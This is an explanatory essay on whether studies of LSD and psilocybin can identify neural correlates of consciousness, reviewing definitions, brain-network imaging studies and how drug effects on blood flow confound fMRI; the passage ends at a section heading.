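# Can psychedelic drugs reveal the neural correlates of consciousness?

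## What a neural correlate of consciousness is, and why psychedelics might reveal one

A neural correlate of consciousness (NCC) is the smallest set of neural events that are jointly sufficient for a conscious experience. A person is conscious in this sense when they are having any experience, such as seeing red, having a toothache or following a thought. Experience stops in dreamless sleep and under deep anaesthesia, and returns in dreams. Even in a waking brain, experience accompanies only part of the activity, and neuroscientists who search for the NCC want to know which part. Since the early 2010s, some have studied volunteers who have taken LSD or psilocybin (the active compound in magic mushrooms), because these drugs sharply change experience for some hours while leaving people awake.

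The search for neural correlates of consciousness, in its present form, dates from Francis Crick and Christof Koch's 1990 paper, *Towards a neurobiological theory of consciousness*. Crick and Koch thought that at any moment some active neural processes probably correlate with consciousness while others do not, and they asked what the differences are. They did not define consciousness, because they thought an early definition would mislead. They also set aside some topics, including self-consciousness and unusual states such as hypnosis and lucid dreaming, unless such a state turned out to be useful in experiments. The case for studying psychedelics is, more or less, that the state they produce is useful in experiments on consciousness.

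Crick and Koch also did not explicitly define the correlate itself in that paper, as Kleiner (2025) points out in *On the Logic of Measuring Neural Correlates of Consciousness*. Most researchers still use the definition that the philosopher David Chalmers (2000) gave in *What is a Neural Correlate of Consciousness?*. He defines an NCC as a minimal neural system whose states match up with states of consciousness, so that, under suitable conditions, each state of the system is sufficient for the matching conscious state.

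A campfire illustrates the terms "sufficient" and "minimal". Dry wood, oxygen and a lit match are jointly sufficient for a fire, though none is enough alone. The set is minimal because removing any member leaves no fire. Adding the colour of the matchbox would leave the set sufficient but no longer minimal. Chalmers needed the word "minimal" because the whole brain is sufficient for feeling pain, and without that word the whole brain would count as the correlate of pain and of every other experience. A sufficient set need not be necessary. A magnifying glass in strong sun can start a fire without a match, and two different brain systems might each be sufficient for pain.

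Nobody expects a strip of visual cortex in a dish to see anything, so a local correlate is enough for experience only in a brain that is otherwise working normally. Chalmers calls the part that varies with the experience the core NCC and treats the rest as background. Klein, Hohwy and Bayne (2020), in *Explanation in the science of consciousness*, reply that the background matters as much as the core, just as oxygen matters as much to a fire as the striking of the match. They add that experiments pick out only the part that differs between one experience and another, which is less than the official definition requires. That seems right, and it gives psychedelic research a more achievable goal. Like nearly every other study in the field, a drug study could at best find a part of the brain's activity that makes a difference to experience.

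### States, contents and the contrastive method

The state NCC is whatever in the brain determines whether someone is conscious. A content NCC is whatever makes an experience the particular experience it is, such as seeing a face or feeling like a self. The two may lie in different places. Chalmers thought it plausible that overall states depend on signals between the cortex and the thalamus, a relay structure deep in the brain, and that contents depend on the cortex. Crick and Koch had warned against confusing what enables consciousness with what constitutes it. They wrote that the midbrain's arousal system has to be working, but that locating consciousness there is a little like thinking that the characteristic part of a television is its electrical supply.

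Usage varies in a way that matters for psychedelics. Klein and colleagues call the state NCC a "generic" NCC and keep the word "state" for overall conditions such as alert wakefulness or dreaming. Chalmers has a similar in-between class, the background state of consciousness, which includes "altered" states. A psychedelic experience belongs there because it is much broader than a single content, such as the sight of a face, yet the person is conscious with or without the drug.

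Researchers look for both kinds of correlate with the contrastive method. They hold everything else as fixed as they can while experience varies, and compare the brain activity. To study contents, they fix the stimulus. If an experimenter shows horizontal stripes to one eye and vertical stripes to the other, the viewer's experience alternates between the two patterns, though nothing on the screen changes. Nikos Logothetis and colleagues trained monkeys to press a bar to indicate which pattern they saw, and recorded from single neurons as they did so. As Chalmers recounts the results, many cells in primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, kept firing for both patterns. In inferior temporal cortex, further along the visual pathway, almost all the active cells were tuned to the pattern the monkey reported. This makes inferior temporal cortex a candidate for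 a content NCC and counts against primary visual cortex.

To find the state NCC, researchers usually compare waking people with people in dreamless sleep, under anaesthesia or in a coma. This comparison is cruder, because a sleeper differs from a waking person in many ways besides experience. One remedy is to wake sleepers repeatedly from the same stage of sleep and compare their brain activity just before they report a dream with their brain activity just before they report no experience.

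A difference in brain activity is still not enough to identify a correlate. Activity that varies with an experience may be the substrate of that experience, but it may also be a prerequisite or a consequence. *The 'correlates' in neural correlates of consciousness* (2012) and *Distilling the neural correlates of consciousness* (Aru, Bachmann and colleagues, 2012) both draw this distinction, and the second gives an example of a prerequisite and one of a consequence. A magnetic pulse to the back of the head sometimes makes a person see a flash. Whether it does depends partly on the phase of a ten-cycle-per-second brain rhythm before the pulse arrives, and the likelihood differs by 15% between opposite phases. There is no flash to experience before the pulse, so the phase can only be a prerequisite. The firing of certain neurons in the medial temporal lobe is a consequence of experience, part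 of forming a memory. These neurons fire when a patient reports recognising a picture and stay silent when the patient does not, but people who have lost this tissue still have experiences from moment to moment, though they can no longer store them.

Lepauvre and Melloni, in *The search for the neural correlate of consciousness*, list attention as a typical prerequisite of conscious experience, and memory and the act of reporting as typical consequences. They hold that contrasts between states need the same care. This certainly applies to LSD, because the drug also changes a person's mood and attention.

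### LSD and psilocybin

LSD works in very small amounts. Shinozuka, Jerotic and colleagues (2024) pooled the published studies in *Synergistic, multi-level understanding of psychedelics*. They count 75 to 109 micrograms of LSD or 15 to 21 milligrams of psilocybin as a medium dose, and treat 100 micrograms of LSD as equivalent to 20 milligrams of psilocybin. In *Direct comparison of the acute effects of lysergic acid diethylamide and psilocybin*, 28 healthy volunteers took a placebo and two doses of each drug on five separate days, without knowing which was which. Their experiences were similar after 100 or 200 micrograms of LSD and 30 milligrams of psilocybin, but clearly weaker after 15 milligrams of psilocybin. Raising the LSD dose from 100 to 200 micrograms brought more ego dissolution (the weakening or loss of the sense of being a self separate from the world), more anxiety and less control.

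The drugs differ more in how long they last. Taken by mouth, LSD lasts longer than psilocybin. In *Acute effects of MDMA and LSD co-administration in a double-blind placebo-controlled study*, the effects of LSD alone lasted 8.4 hours on average. Some researchers inject psilocybin instead, which suits a scanner better. Roseman, Leech and colleagues (2014) write in *The effects of psilocybin and MDMA on between-network resting state functional connectivity* that the effects of 2 milligrams injected over one minute begin as the injection ends, peak after about five minutes, and are gone within an hour.

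The classic psychedelics (LSD, psilocybin, DMT and mescaline) act mainly by activating the serotonin 2A receptor, a protein on the surface of neurons that normally responds to the brain's own serotonin. Drugs that block this receptor remove most or all of the experience. According to Shinozuka and colleagues, between 86 and 100% of the excitatory cells in the middle and upper layers of the cortex carry the genetic message for making this receptor, in both humans and monkeys. LSD also binds to dopamine receptors, and other serotonin receptors may contribute to the effects of psychedelics. Still, in *Comparative acute effects of mescaline, lysergic acid diethylamide, and psilocybin*, people given LSD, psilocybin or a high dose of mescaline rated the peak of the experience about equally, which is some reason to treat the psychedelic state as a single state with one main cause.

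Researchers usually measure that state with the Altered States of Consciousness scale. Volunteers rate 94 items by marking a point on a line for each, and the researchers combine the ratings into five dimensions. Oceanic boundlessness covers a blissful loosening of the self and a sense of unity with the world. Anxious ego dissolution covers a frightening version of this loosening, in which thought and self-control break down. Visionary restructuralisation covers changes in seeing and in what things mean, from geometric patterns to full scenes. The other two dimensions are auditory alterations and reduction of vigilance. Many studies instead report eleven narrower subscales, such as "experience of unity" and "disembodiment". Because more than one part of the scale covers the sense of self, a correlation between a brain measure and "ego dissolution" may depend on which part the researchers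 used.

Shinozuka and colleagues found that, at medium doses of either drug, people score highest on the visual and boundlessness dimensions and lower on anxious ego dissolution and auditory change. The researchers rate their certainty in this evidence as low, partly because small studies with large effects were over-represented for three of the five dimensions. The timing of the questionnaire is also a weakness. In *Effective connectivity changes in LSD-induced altered states of consciousness in humans*, volunteers lay in the scanner 75 and 300 minutes after taking LSD but filled in the questionnaire 12 hours after taking it, so their scores relied on memory.

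### What the recordings measure

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (functional MRI) measures neural activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. When neurons in a patch of brain become more active, nearby vessels deliver more oxygen-rich blood than the tissue uses. Haemoglobin responds differently to a magnetic field with and without oxygen, so the scanner's signal rises, several seconds after the neural activity. The method's strength is that it can cover the whole brain. The psilocybin scans that Roseman and colleagues analysed did so every three seconds, in cubes three millimetres wide. Chalmers objected in 2000 that such images generally show that a region is active without showing what its neurons represent, and this is still a fair criticism of much of the work on content NCCs.

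Electroencephalography (EEG) measures small voltage changes through electrodes on the scalp. These come from large groups of neighbouring cortical neurons that receive input at the same time. EEG can follow changes within thousandths of a second, but the skull smears the signal, so it is hard to tell where in the brain a change began. When Shinozuka and colleagues looked for locations to pool, they found that most EEG studies of psychedelics had not tried to identify them.

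Magnetoencephalography (MEG) detects the magnetic fields that the same currents produce. These fields pass through the skull almost undisturbed, so MEG locates sources better than EEG, at least near the surface of the brain, and it is just as fast. It needs very sensitive detectors in a shielded room, and few groups have one. By 2024, Shinozuka and colleagues had counted 30 functional MRI studies of psychedelics with original data, 25 EEG datasets from after the 1960s, and two MEG datasets.

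Much of the functional MRI work concerns functional connectivity, or how closely the activity of two brain regions rises and falls together over time. Because a third region may drive both, a high correlation does not show that either influences the other. Estimates of directed influence, called effective connectivity, require a model of how the regions interact. Regions whose activity rises and falls together while a person rests form resting-state networks, and researchers measure connectivity within or between these networks. Roseman and colleagues, for example, extracted one time course from each of 13 networks and estimated the coupling of all 78 pairs.

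Psychedelic researchers discuss the default mode network more than any other. It is a set of association areas that are more active when people rest than when they work at a task, and other studies link it to thought about oneself, which makes it an obvious place to start looking for a neural correlate of the self. Its activity tends to fall when the networks for outward attention become active, and Roseman and colleagues suggest that this opposition may underlie the ordinary distinction between looking outward and looking inward. There is also a pharmacological reason to start there. One study that Shinozuka and colleagues cite found that serotonin 2A receptors are densest in primary visual cortex and in the posterior cingulate cortex, a core region of the default mode network. Those locations fit the visual changes and the loss of self well. But receptor density shows only where a drug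 can act, and the experience may depend on activity downstream of those sites.

### Why researchers expected the drugs to help

Before the psychedelic revival, most research on consciousness compared normal waking with states of reduced consciousness such as sleep, anaesthesia and coma. Roseman and colleagues explain the appeal of psychedelics using a common model in which consciousness has two parameters, wakefulness and awareness, that mostly rise and fall together. Dreaming sleep is an exception, with more awareness than its low wakefulness would predict. Another is the vegetative state, in which patients open their eyes but show no sign of awareness. Roseman and colleagues argue that psilocybin does not lower wakefulness, and that it changes awareness in a way that it would be misleading to call a reduction. Volunteers can also lie in a scanner and describe the experience afterwards,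 and researchers can vary the dose and give the same person a placebo on another day.

Volunteers on the drug stay awake and can answer questions, which is enough for the argument, but they report feeling less alert. Reduction of vigilance is among the higher-scoring dimensions in the pooled scores of Shinozuka and colleagues. A brain difference between the drug and the placebo could therefore partly reflect drowsiness.

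Others have hoped that psychedelics could even explain why there is any experience at all. Yaden, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Psychedelics and Consciousness*, see little reason to expect this from psychedelics or any other current tool. They think the drugs are relevant to the contents of consciousness, which include perception, emotion, attention and the sense of self.

That leaves two easily confused questions that an experiment might answer. One is what makes a brain conscious at all, and the other is what shapes the experience it has. Comparing psilocybin with a placebo bears directly on the second question, but only indirectly on the first, because volunteers are conscious before, during and after the drug experience. Suppose some brain measure is high in waking and low in dreamless sleep. If it stays at its waking level while a person's sense of self and surroundings breaks down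 on the drug, it probably tracks whether there is experience, and little of what the experience is like.

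## Brain scans at rest: how far LSD and psilocybin loosen brain networks

Since 2012, studies with larger samples and shared methods have mostly confirmed that LSD and psilocybin make brain networks less separate, so that activity in different networks rises and falls together more than usual. They have made it much less certain that the drugs also make activity less synchronized within each network. Together, these two effects make up the best-known claim about what the drugs do to the brain, which is that they dissolve its networks. Most of the evidence comes from resting-state scans, in which volunteers lie still without a task while researchers compare a drug with a placebo. If both effects were real, the brain's ordinary division into networks would be a candidate for a content NCC, because it would break down when ordinary experience does.

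### The Imperial College studies

Robin Carhart-Harris, David Nutt and their colleagues at Imperial College London did much of the early work. For *Neural correlates of the psychedelic state as determined by fMRI studies* (2012), Carhart-Harris, Erritzoe and colleagues injected each volunteer with 2 milligrams of psilocybin in the scanner to record the change from normal waking as it happened. They scanned two groups of 15 people, all of whom had taken a hallucinogen before. They measured blood flow in one group with arterial spin labelling, a form of MRI that tracks the water in arterial blood, and used ordinary functional MRI in the other.

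The scans showed only decreases, although scientists had commonly assumed that psychedelics increase neural activity. In both groups the signal fell in the medial prefrontal cortex and the posterior cingulate cortex, two hubs of the default mode network. Blood flow in the posterior cingulate fell by up to 20% in some volunteers. People whose blood flow fell more in the anterior cingulate, near the front of the brain, tended to rate the drug's effects as more intense (a correlation of −0.55).

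The connectivity result came from a follow-up analysis. The researchers chose a "seed" region in the medial prefrontal cortex, because activity had fallen there, and looked for places whose coupling with it changed after the injection. The posterior cingulate became less coupled to it. They concluded that decreased activity and connectivity in the brain's hubs cause the psychedelic experience. That was a strong conclusion to draw from one seed region in 15 people, since the drug might have changed experience in some other way and lowered this coupling as a side effect. An older study had found that the brain uses more glucose after psilocybin, which is hard to reconcile with a general fall in activity. Carhart-Harris and colleagues suggested that glucose use might rebound after the short period their scans covered.

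In 2014, Roseman and colleagues reused the functional MRI group's scans to look at whole networks. They started from standard network maps that other researchers had produced by independent component analysis, which splits scans into patterns of regions that vary together and keeps the patterns as statistically separate as possible. They fitted these maps to each volunteer's scan and compared the coupling of the networks during five minutes on psilocybin and five minutes on placebo.

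Most of the network pairs that changed reliably became more strongly coupled. Many of these pairs joined a visual network to an association network, such as the dorsal attention network or the frontoparietal networks, which help control deliberate thought. The default mode network became more coupled to one of the visual networks and to the auditory network. The sensorimotor network became less coupled to all three visual networks. Psilocybin thus strengthened coupling between association and sensory networks and weakened it between some sensory networks, a pattern that reappeared in a 2026 analysis of much more data.

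Roseman and colleagues also compared psilocybin with MDMA, which improves mood and heightens sensations but does not alter consciousness as fundamentally. They excluded 11 of the 25 MDMA volunteers for rating the drug's intensity below 50%, and one more for moving too much. The remaining 13 gave an average rating of 69%, against 67% for psilocybin. MDMA changed the coupling between networks much less. MDMA is a better control than a saltwater injection because volunteers on both drugs felt strong effects. However, the two groups were small and were scanned in different machines. The researchers' suggestion that the changes might be exclusive to classic psychedelics has not held up well.

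Carhart-Harris, Muthukumaraswamy and colleagues (2016) reported the first modern imaging study of LSD in *Neural correlates of the LSD experience revealed by multimodal neuroimaging*. They injected 20 volunteers with 75 micrograms each and obtained usable MRI scans from 15. Blood flow rose in the visual cortex and did not change reliably in the other networks, whereas psilocybin had caused widespread decreases. Because the two drugs produce similar experiences, a fall in blood flow in the hubs is unlikely to be essential to the psychedelic state.

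Connectivity looked more consistent across the two drugs. Under LSD, as under psilocybin, the prefrontal seed region and the posterior cingulate became less coupled. Primary visual cortex became coupled to many other regions. The researchers divided the brain into 12 networks, and connectivity fell within all of them. Of the 66 possible pairs of networks, eight became less separate and one became more separate. That pair was a visual network and the right frontoparietal network. This was an early sign that the details might not be stable, since psilocybin had brought the same frontoparietal network closer to two other visual networks.

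A separate team in Brazil had meanwhile reported weaker connectivity in the default mode network after ayahuasca, a brew that contains DMT. The team scanned nine people and did not use a placebo. Both parts of the claim now had some support, but from studies of very few people.

### Scanning the same people many times

Small studies like these average over people whose networks differ in shape and position. In *Psilocybin desynchronizes the human brain* (2024), Siegel, Subramanian and colleagues instead scanned seven healthy adults many times each. The participants, who included an author of the paper, had all taken a psychedelic before, but not in the previous six months. One volunteer could not tolerate the scanner on psilocybin and had trouble staying awake in many later scans, so the main results come from the other six.

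Each volunteer made about 18 visits to the scanner over several weeks. In one session they swallowed 25 milligrams of psilocybin. In another, one or two weeks before or after, they took 40 milligrams of methylphenidate (Ritalin), a stimulant the researchers chose because it raises heart rate and arousal about as much as psilocybin does. The volunteers did not know in advance which drug they would get in which session. Four of them came back 6 to 12 months later for a second dose of psilocybin, this time knowing what it was.

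To measure change, the researchers mapped how strongly each point in the brain correlated with everywhere else, then calculated how far that connectivity map lay from the same person's maps on ordinary days. They set the usual difference between one day and another at 1. On this scale, methylphenidate scored 1.10, doing a task 1.22, scans with a lot of head movement 1.29, and psilocybin 3.52. The difference between one person and another was 3.53, so a volunteer on psilocybin differed from their own sober baseline about as much as two people normally differ from each other. Increased arousal cannot account for an effect of that size.

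The score of 3.52 measures the size of the change but not what kind of change took place. To find out, Siegel and colleagues used multidimensional scaling, which places similar scans close together without any information about who was in the scanner or what they had taken. The dimension that accounted for the most variation separated the psilocybin scans from the rest, except in one session where the volunteer had vomited half an hour after the dose and had presumably absorbed less of it. The researchers then scored the older Imperial College scans on the same dimension, and the score rose in nearly all of the nine people who had received psilocybin and the 16 who had received LSD.

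A high score mainly reflected weaker separation between the default mode network and the networks for attention and control, which are usually less active when the default mode network is more active. Connectivity within networks changed less. Siegel and colleagues add that nitrous oxide and ketamine, which are not classic psychedelics, produce a similar loss of separation. The pattern may therefore be common to a wider class of altered states, or it may come from some shared action of these drugs that has little to do with experience.

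The paper attributes these changes to desynchronisation. Recordings from neurons suggest that psychedelics stop groups of neurons that usually fire together from doing so, rather than simply raising or lowering firing. Siegel and colleagues looked for the same effect in MRI by measuring how many separate spatial patterns are needed to account for whole-brain activity. Their measure is 0 if every point has the same time course and 1 if every point varies independently. It rose in all six volunteers on psilocybin, most strongly in association cortex and hardly at all in primary sensory and motor cortex. It also rose in the Imperial College LSD scans.

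Connectivity changed most in the default mode network. To check whether the network's size and position could explain this, the researchers randomly rotated the map of each network around the surface of the cortex 1,000 times. Only the default mode network changed more than its randomly placed copies did. Participants also tended to rate their experiences as more mystical in sessions with larger changes across the brain.

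In some sessions, volunteers did a simple task after the resting scans. They saw a picture while hearing a phrase, and pressed a button to indicate whether the two matched. In the drug sessions, they answered more than 80% of the trials correctly. Psilocybin changed connectivity less during the task than at rest, and also desynchronised the brain less. The task always came after the resting scans, when the drug might have been wearing off, but the researchers report that the result held when they checked for an effect of scan order. They compare the task's effect with "grounding", in which a therapist helps someone through an overwhelming experience by directing their attention outward.

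Desynchronisation weakened during the task, so if it is part of what produces the psychedelic experience, the experience should have weakened too. Siegel and colleagues could not check this because the volunteers' questionnaire covered each session as a whole. The finding also suggests that resting scans partly record how the drug affects an unoccupied mind, and that the same dose would look milder in someone doing a task.

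The researchers also followed the volunteers for three weeks after the dose. Overall connectivity returned to normal, with a score of 1.05 on the same scale. But the correlation between the anterior hippocampus, part of a structure important for memory, and the default mode network was still weaker, at 0.163 compared with 0.180 before psilocybin. Methylphenidate did not produce this change. The correlation had returned to its old level by the later visit, although only four people took part in it. The change is small, and the paper's p-values are not corrected for the number of tests. It may matter for the drug's effects on depression, as the researchers hope, but it is not a correlate of the psychedelic experience, because it lasted for weeks after the experience ended.

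### Pooling the scans of eleven studies

Six people are too few to show how general a pattern is. Girn, Doss and colleagues (2026), in *An international mega-analysis of psychedelic drug effects on brain circuit function*, pooled nearly every set of resting scans that researchers had collected from healthy adults on a classic psychedelic. A mega-analysis reanalyses the scans themselves, whereas a meta-analysis combines published results. Only one eligible site, in Copenhagen, could not contribute, because of data protection rules. The team analysed 267 people from 11 datasets in five countries, although the samples in their table add up to 273. Most of the data came from studies of psilocybin and LSD, with one study each of mescaline, DMT and ayahuasca.

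Every laboratory ran the same image-processing software on its own scans. The researchers then divided the cortex into 100 regions and grouped these into 17 subnetworks, which split the default mode network into three parts (A, B and C). They calculated how much the correlations within each subnetwork, and between each pair of subnetworks, differed between drug and placebo.

Girn and colleagues first calculated simple averages, but large changes in a few people or one dataset can make an average effect look impressive. They therefore also fitted a Bayesian hierarchical model, which estimates the effects of all the drugs together while allowing for differences between drugs and between studies. For each drug, the model gives a range of possible values for the change in correlation and the probability of each. They counted an effect as robust if this range was narrow, well away from zero, and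 similar across drugs. They set no cut-off because they considered any cut-off arbitrary, so deciding what counts as robust still takes some judgement.

The most robust result was stronger coupling between association networks and sensory networks. The clearest increases were between the visual networks and parts A and B of the default mode network, and between the visual networks and two of the three frontoparietal subnetworks. One frontoparietal subnetwork also became more coupled to the somatomotor network, which handles movement and bodily sensation. The dorsal striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps to select actions, became more coupled to the visual and somatomotor networks. LSD and psilocybin produced virtually identical changes, and mescaline's were similar but patchier. DMT had the largest average effects, but the estimates were very uncertain. Ayahuasca's effects differed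 from those of all the other drugs, but the sample was only the nine people from Brazil. Most volunteers in the London and St Louis studies had taken a psychedelic before. ScienceAlert, a science news site, reports that psilocybin also made networks less separate in people who had never tried a psychedelic, in a 62-person study at Monash University.

Neuroscientists often describe the cortex as a hierarchy that runs from sensory areas up to association areas, which process more abstract information. Girn and colleagues think psychedelics may flatten this hierarchy in either of two ways. Association areas might influence sensory areas more than usual, in which case hallucinations could come from memory and imagination altering perception. Sensory signals might instead travel further up the hierarchy than usual, with less interpretation on the way. These would be quite different neural correlates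 of the same experience, and resting-state correlations are consistent with both possibilities.

The model gave much less support to the idea that connectivity within networks breaks down. On average, connectivity fell within almost every subnetwork, but the model's estimates of the decrease were weak to moderate and differed between drugs, and many overlapped zero. The decreases were most consistent within the visual and somatomotor networks. They were smaller and less reliable in the association networks, including parts A and B of the default mode network, though part C was an exception. Many researchers had hoped to explain the loss of the sense of self by the breakdown of the default mode network, but that breakdown is among the least secure parts of the original claim.

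The default mode network changed most in the St Louis volunteers but lost little of its internal correlation here. These findings are compatible because Siegel and colleagues measured change in all of a region's connections, including those to other networks. The network's regions can stay nearly as correlated with one another as before while their correlations with the rest of the brain change a great deal.

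Evidence was also weak for the popular account that psychedelics stop the thalamus from filtering the signals that reach the cortex. Average coupling between the thalamus and sensory cortex increased, but the model's estimates mostly overlapped zero. They leaned slightly negative or moderately positive depending on whether the researchers had first removed the signal that the whole brain shares (global signal regression). Chalmers thought it plausible that communication between thalamus and cortex supports being conscious at all. If it does, we would expect it to survive in volunteers who remain conscious, but an estimate whose sign depends on the processing is poor evidence that it survives.

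The mega-analysis includes the Imperial College and St Louis scans, so it is not an independent check on the studies above. It can show which of the earlier findings survive when one team handles all the data in the same way. The team could not control the strength of the scanners, which ranged from 1.5 to 7 tesla, or the delay between dose and scan, which ranged from almost nothing when researchers injected the drug in the scanner to about two hours when participants swallowed it.

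### Why single studies disagreed

Before 2026, studies sometimes disagreed sharply. Several groups had measured global connectivity, the average correlation between one region and all the others. One group found that under psilocybin, DMT and LSD it rose in association cortex and fell in sensory cortex. A group in Zurich found almost exactly the reverse under LSD and psilocybin. Girn and colleagues also cite a 2018 comparison of two LSD datasets and one psilocybin dataset, in which Felix Müller and colleagues found no increase in between-network connectivity that all three shared.

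Small samples explain some of this, since the average of 15 people depends heavily on which 15 they are. Differences in dose and timing must explain some more. Girn and colleagues attribute much of the rest to the many choices researchers make in processing and analyzing scans. For example, global signal regression generally lowered the mega-analysis's estimates of within-network connectivity further.

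Studies also differ in how they measure connectivity within a network. Most of the earlier studies that found a decrease used independent component analysis. In this method, researchers take a ready-made map of a network, extract its time course from a volunteer's scan, and measure how strongly each point in the network follows that time course. They usually fit the time courses of all the networks at once. Girn and colleagues instead correlated the regions of a network directly with one another.

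The two methods can give different results for the same brain. Suppose activity in the regions of the default mode network keeps rising and falling together, but the regions also begin to share some activity with the visual network. The correlations among them may hardly change. But when researchers fit all the networks' time courses at once, the visual network's time course now accounts for part of the activity in each region, so the region's weight on its own network can fall. Some of the reported disintegration may therefore result from networks becoming less separate. Girn and colleagues accept that their choice of method may have affected their result, but leave open how much of the disagreement it explains. They still think earlier work may have overestimated how robust the disintegration within networks is.

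A related problem is that Roseman and colleagues expressed coupling between networks as an unstandardised regression weight, which, unlike a correlation, depends on the relative size of the two networks' fluctuations. In the simplest case, the weight for predicting network Y from network X is *r* × (σ<sub>Y</sub>/σ<sub>X</sub>), where *r* is the correlation and each σ is the size of that network's fluctuations. Roseman and colleagues averaged the weights from both directions, but for a positive correlation the average is still larger than *r* whenever the two networks fluctuate by different amounts. A drug that shrank one network's fluctuations more than another's could therefore seem to strengthen their coupling without making them more correlated. This is a real concern because LSD reduced the size of the fluctuations in most networks in the 2016 study. It does not affect the main between-network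 result, which Girn and colleagues found with plain correlations.

The definition of a network matters too. The 12 studies in a 2024 meta-analysis by Shinozuka and colleagues had divided the brain in different ways, so the researchers mapped each reported connection onto seven standard networks. They kept a running total for each pair of networks, adding to it when a connection had strengthened and subtracting when one had weakened. They used scans of sober people to estimate what chance would produce. LSD seemed to strengthen connectivity within the default mode network, but this result came largely from a single study, and from regions such as the frontal pole, which the standard atlas places in that network but most researchers do not count among its core regions.

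Across all the drugs, Shinozuka and colleagues found that coupling rose between most pairs of networks. Connectivity fell within the visual, ventral attention and default mode networks, and rose within the dorsal attention and frontoparietal networks. They also found stronger coupling between the anterior thalamus and the cortex. They rated their certainty in this evidence as low. In both their meta-analysis and the mega-analysis, networks became less separate and the visual network lost some internal connectivity. The results differ for the default mode network, the thalamus and the frontoparietal network, for which Girn and colleagues found no reliable internal change.

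The mega-analysis deserves more weight on these points because the meta-analysis relied on connections that earlier researchers had reported as significant, so its results depend on their choices of regions and methods. Researchers had re-analysed the data of one early study at least seven times, but Shinozuka and colleagues counted each dataset only once in the meta-analysis. Because of such re-analyses, the literature on psychedelics and connectivity covers far fewer people than its number of papers suggests.

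### One change or several

All of these analyses treat a drug's effect as one overall change in connectivity. In *Unmixing the Psychedelic Connectome*, Bhavaraju, Mason and colleagues (2026) tested whether psilocybin's effect is instead a mixture of several changes. They applied independent component analysis to tables of connectivity, whereas earlier studies had applied it to brain activity. The method treats each person's table of correlations as a blend of a few underlying patterns, and estimates both the patterns and how strongly each appears in each person.

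Two patterns stood out, and they were uncorrelated with each other. One was stronger in people with more psilocin, the active substance the body makes from psilocybin, in their blood. The other was associated with worse performance on a visual test of divergent thinking, which is the ability to come up with many different answers to an open question. The preprint of *Unmixing the Psychedelic Connectome* said the findings "demonstrate" that the psilocybin state is a composite. The published version calls them consistent with that view, which better reflects what correlations between people can establish.

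If they are right, a comparison of psilocybin with a placebo combines changes that have different causes and different effects on the mind. A pattern that follows the level of the drug in the blood could come from any of its actions, including some that don't affect experience. The pattern that goes with poorer divergent thinking is more directly related to the mind, but people can do badly on such a test for many reasons, and their scores don't describe what they were experiencing. Either pattern, both or neither could belong to the correlate of the psychedelic experience, and finding out which would require the volunteers' own reports.

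## Whether the scans measure neurons: blood flow, movement and blinding

Every network finding so far comes from functional MRI, which tracks neural activity only through changes in blood oxygen. Experiments on rodents show that psychedelics change how blood flow responds to neural activity, and there are signs of the same change in people. Volunteers on these drugs also move more, their hearts beat faster, and they can usually tell that they have not taken the placebo. Any of these effects could make a drug scan differ from a placebo scan. The evidence for stronger coupling between association and sensory networks holds up fairly well against these objections, but the evidence for weaker coupling within networks does not.

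### From neural activity to the scanner's signal

When a group of neurons becomes active, it uses more oxygen and signals to the blood vessels around it. Excitatory neurons trigger the release of prostaglandin E2 and some inhibitory neurons release nitric oxide, both of which widen the vessels. The extra blood washes out haemoglobin that has given up its oxygen. That form of haemoglobin weakens the scanner's signal, so the signal rises. Other cells then narrow the vessels again, and flow returns to its resting level, often after dipping below it.

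Neuroscientists call this link between activity and flow neurovascular coupling. Because of it, a brief burst of neural activity appears in a scan as a wave lasting many seconds. Researchers comparing a drug with a placebo usually assume that the wave has the same shape under both.

Serotonin acts on blood vessels as well as neurons, and several kinds of serotonin receptor sit on the cells that control vessel width. Buchborn (2020) notes that these include the serotonin 2A receptor, the main target of psychedelics. A drug that activates it could therefore widen or narrow vessels, or change how long they stay wide, while neurons fire as before. A change in blood flow may then not reflect a change in neural activity.

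### Neurons and blood flow measured together

Researchers can test this by recording neurons and blood flow in the same animal. In *Neurovascular and neuroimaging effects of the hallucinogenic serotonin receptor agonist psilocin*, researchers gave rats psilocin and stimulated their whiskers. In the area of cortex that handles touch, neurons responded less than usual, but at some rates of stimulation blood flow rose more than usual. Breathing extra carbon dioxide, which widens vessels, still raised blood flow by the normal amount. The vessels could evidently still react, so the drug had probably changed how they responded to neural activity.

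In a 2025 *Nature Neuroscience* study, Jonah Padawer-Curry, Adam Bauer and their colleagues at Washington University in St Louis gave mice DOI, a psychedelic that activates the serotonin 2A receptor. They tracked neural activity and blood oxygen at the same time with wide-field optical imaging, which films the surface of the cortex. In The Transmitter's *Psychedelics muddy fMRI results* (2025), Bauer says that the two signals sometimes changed in opposite directions. In some regions neural activity rose while the blood signal fell, and in others the reverse happened, both at rest and when the researchers stimulated the whiskers. The coupling between the two signals changed most in regions that human studies of psychedelics often single out, including the prefrontal cortex and the anterior and posterior cingulate.

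According to WashU's *Psychedelics disrupt normal link between brain's neuronal activity and blood flow*, blocking a serotonin receptor with a second drug removed the effects on blood flow, and psilocybin produced similar results in mice.

Zirkel, Isaacson and colleagues (2026), in *Psilocybin Prolongs the Neurovascular Coupling Response in Mouse Visual Cortex*, used a microscope to record individual neurons and the speed of blood in nearby capillaries in awake mice. The mice watched moving stripes for six seconds at a time, over 25 trials, before and after an injection of psilocybin or salt water. The neurons responded just as strongly after psilocybin. Blood in the capillaries sped up as usual but took longer to slow down. Blocking the serotonin 2A receptor beforehand weakened this effect, although the result with the blocker did not differ reliably from either psilocybin alone or the control.

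A slower return to normal can raise functional connectivity without any change in the neurons. Suppose two regions become active three seconds apart. If each blood response is short, the first is mostly over when the second begins, so the two signals are only weakly correlated. If each response lasts twice as long, they overlap and the correlation rises. Zirkel and colleagues tested this in a computer model of 80 connected brain regions. They ran 20 one-minute simulations twice with identical neural activity, once with the blood response they had measured before psilocybin and once with the one they had measured after it. Correlations between nearly all pairs of regions were higher with the second response.

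Zirkel and colleagues recorded only one area of the mouse brain, and only excitatory neurons in its upper layers. Many of the cells that carry the serotonin 2A receptor lie deeper and may well have responded differently. The effect also depends on the drug. When the same team gave mice DOI, the blood response became shorter, which in their model would lower the correlations. Psychedelics altered coupling in studies of both rats and mice, but the changes differed between studies, so there is not yet a formula for correcting human scans.

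### Blood flow in people

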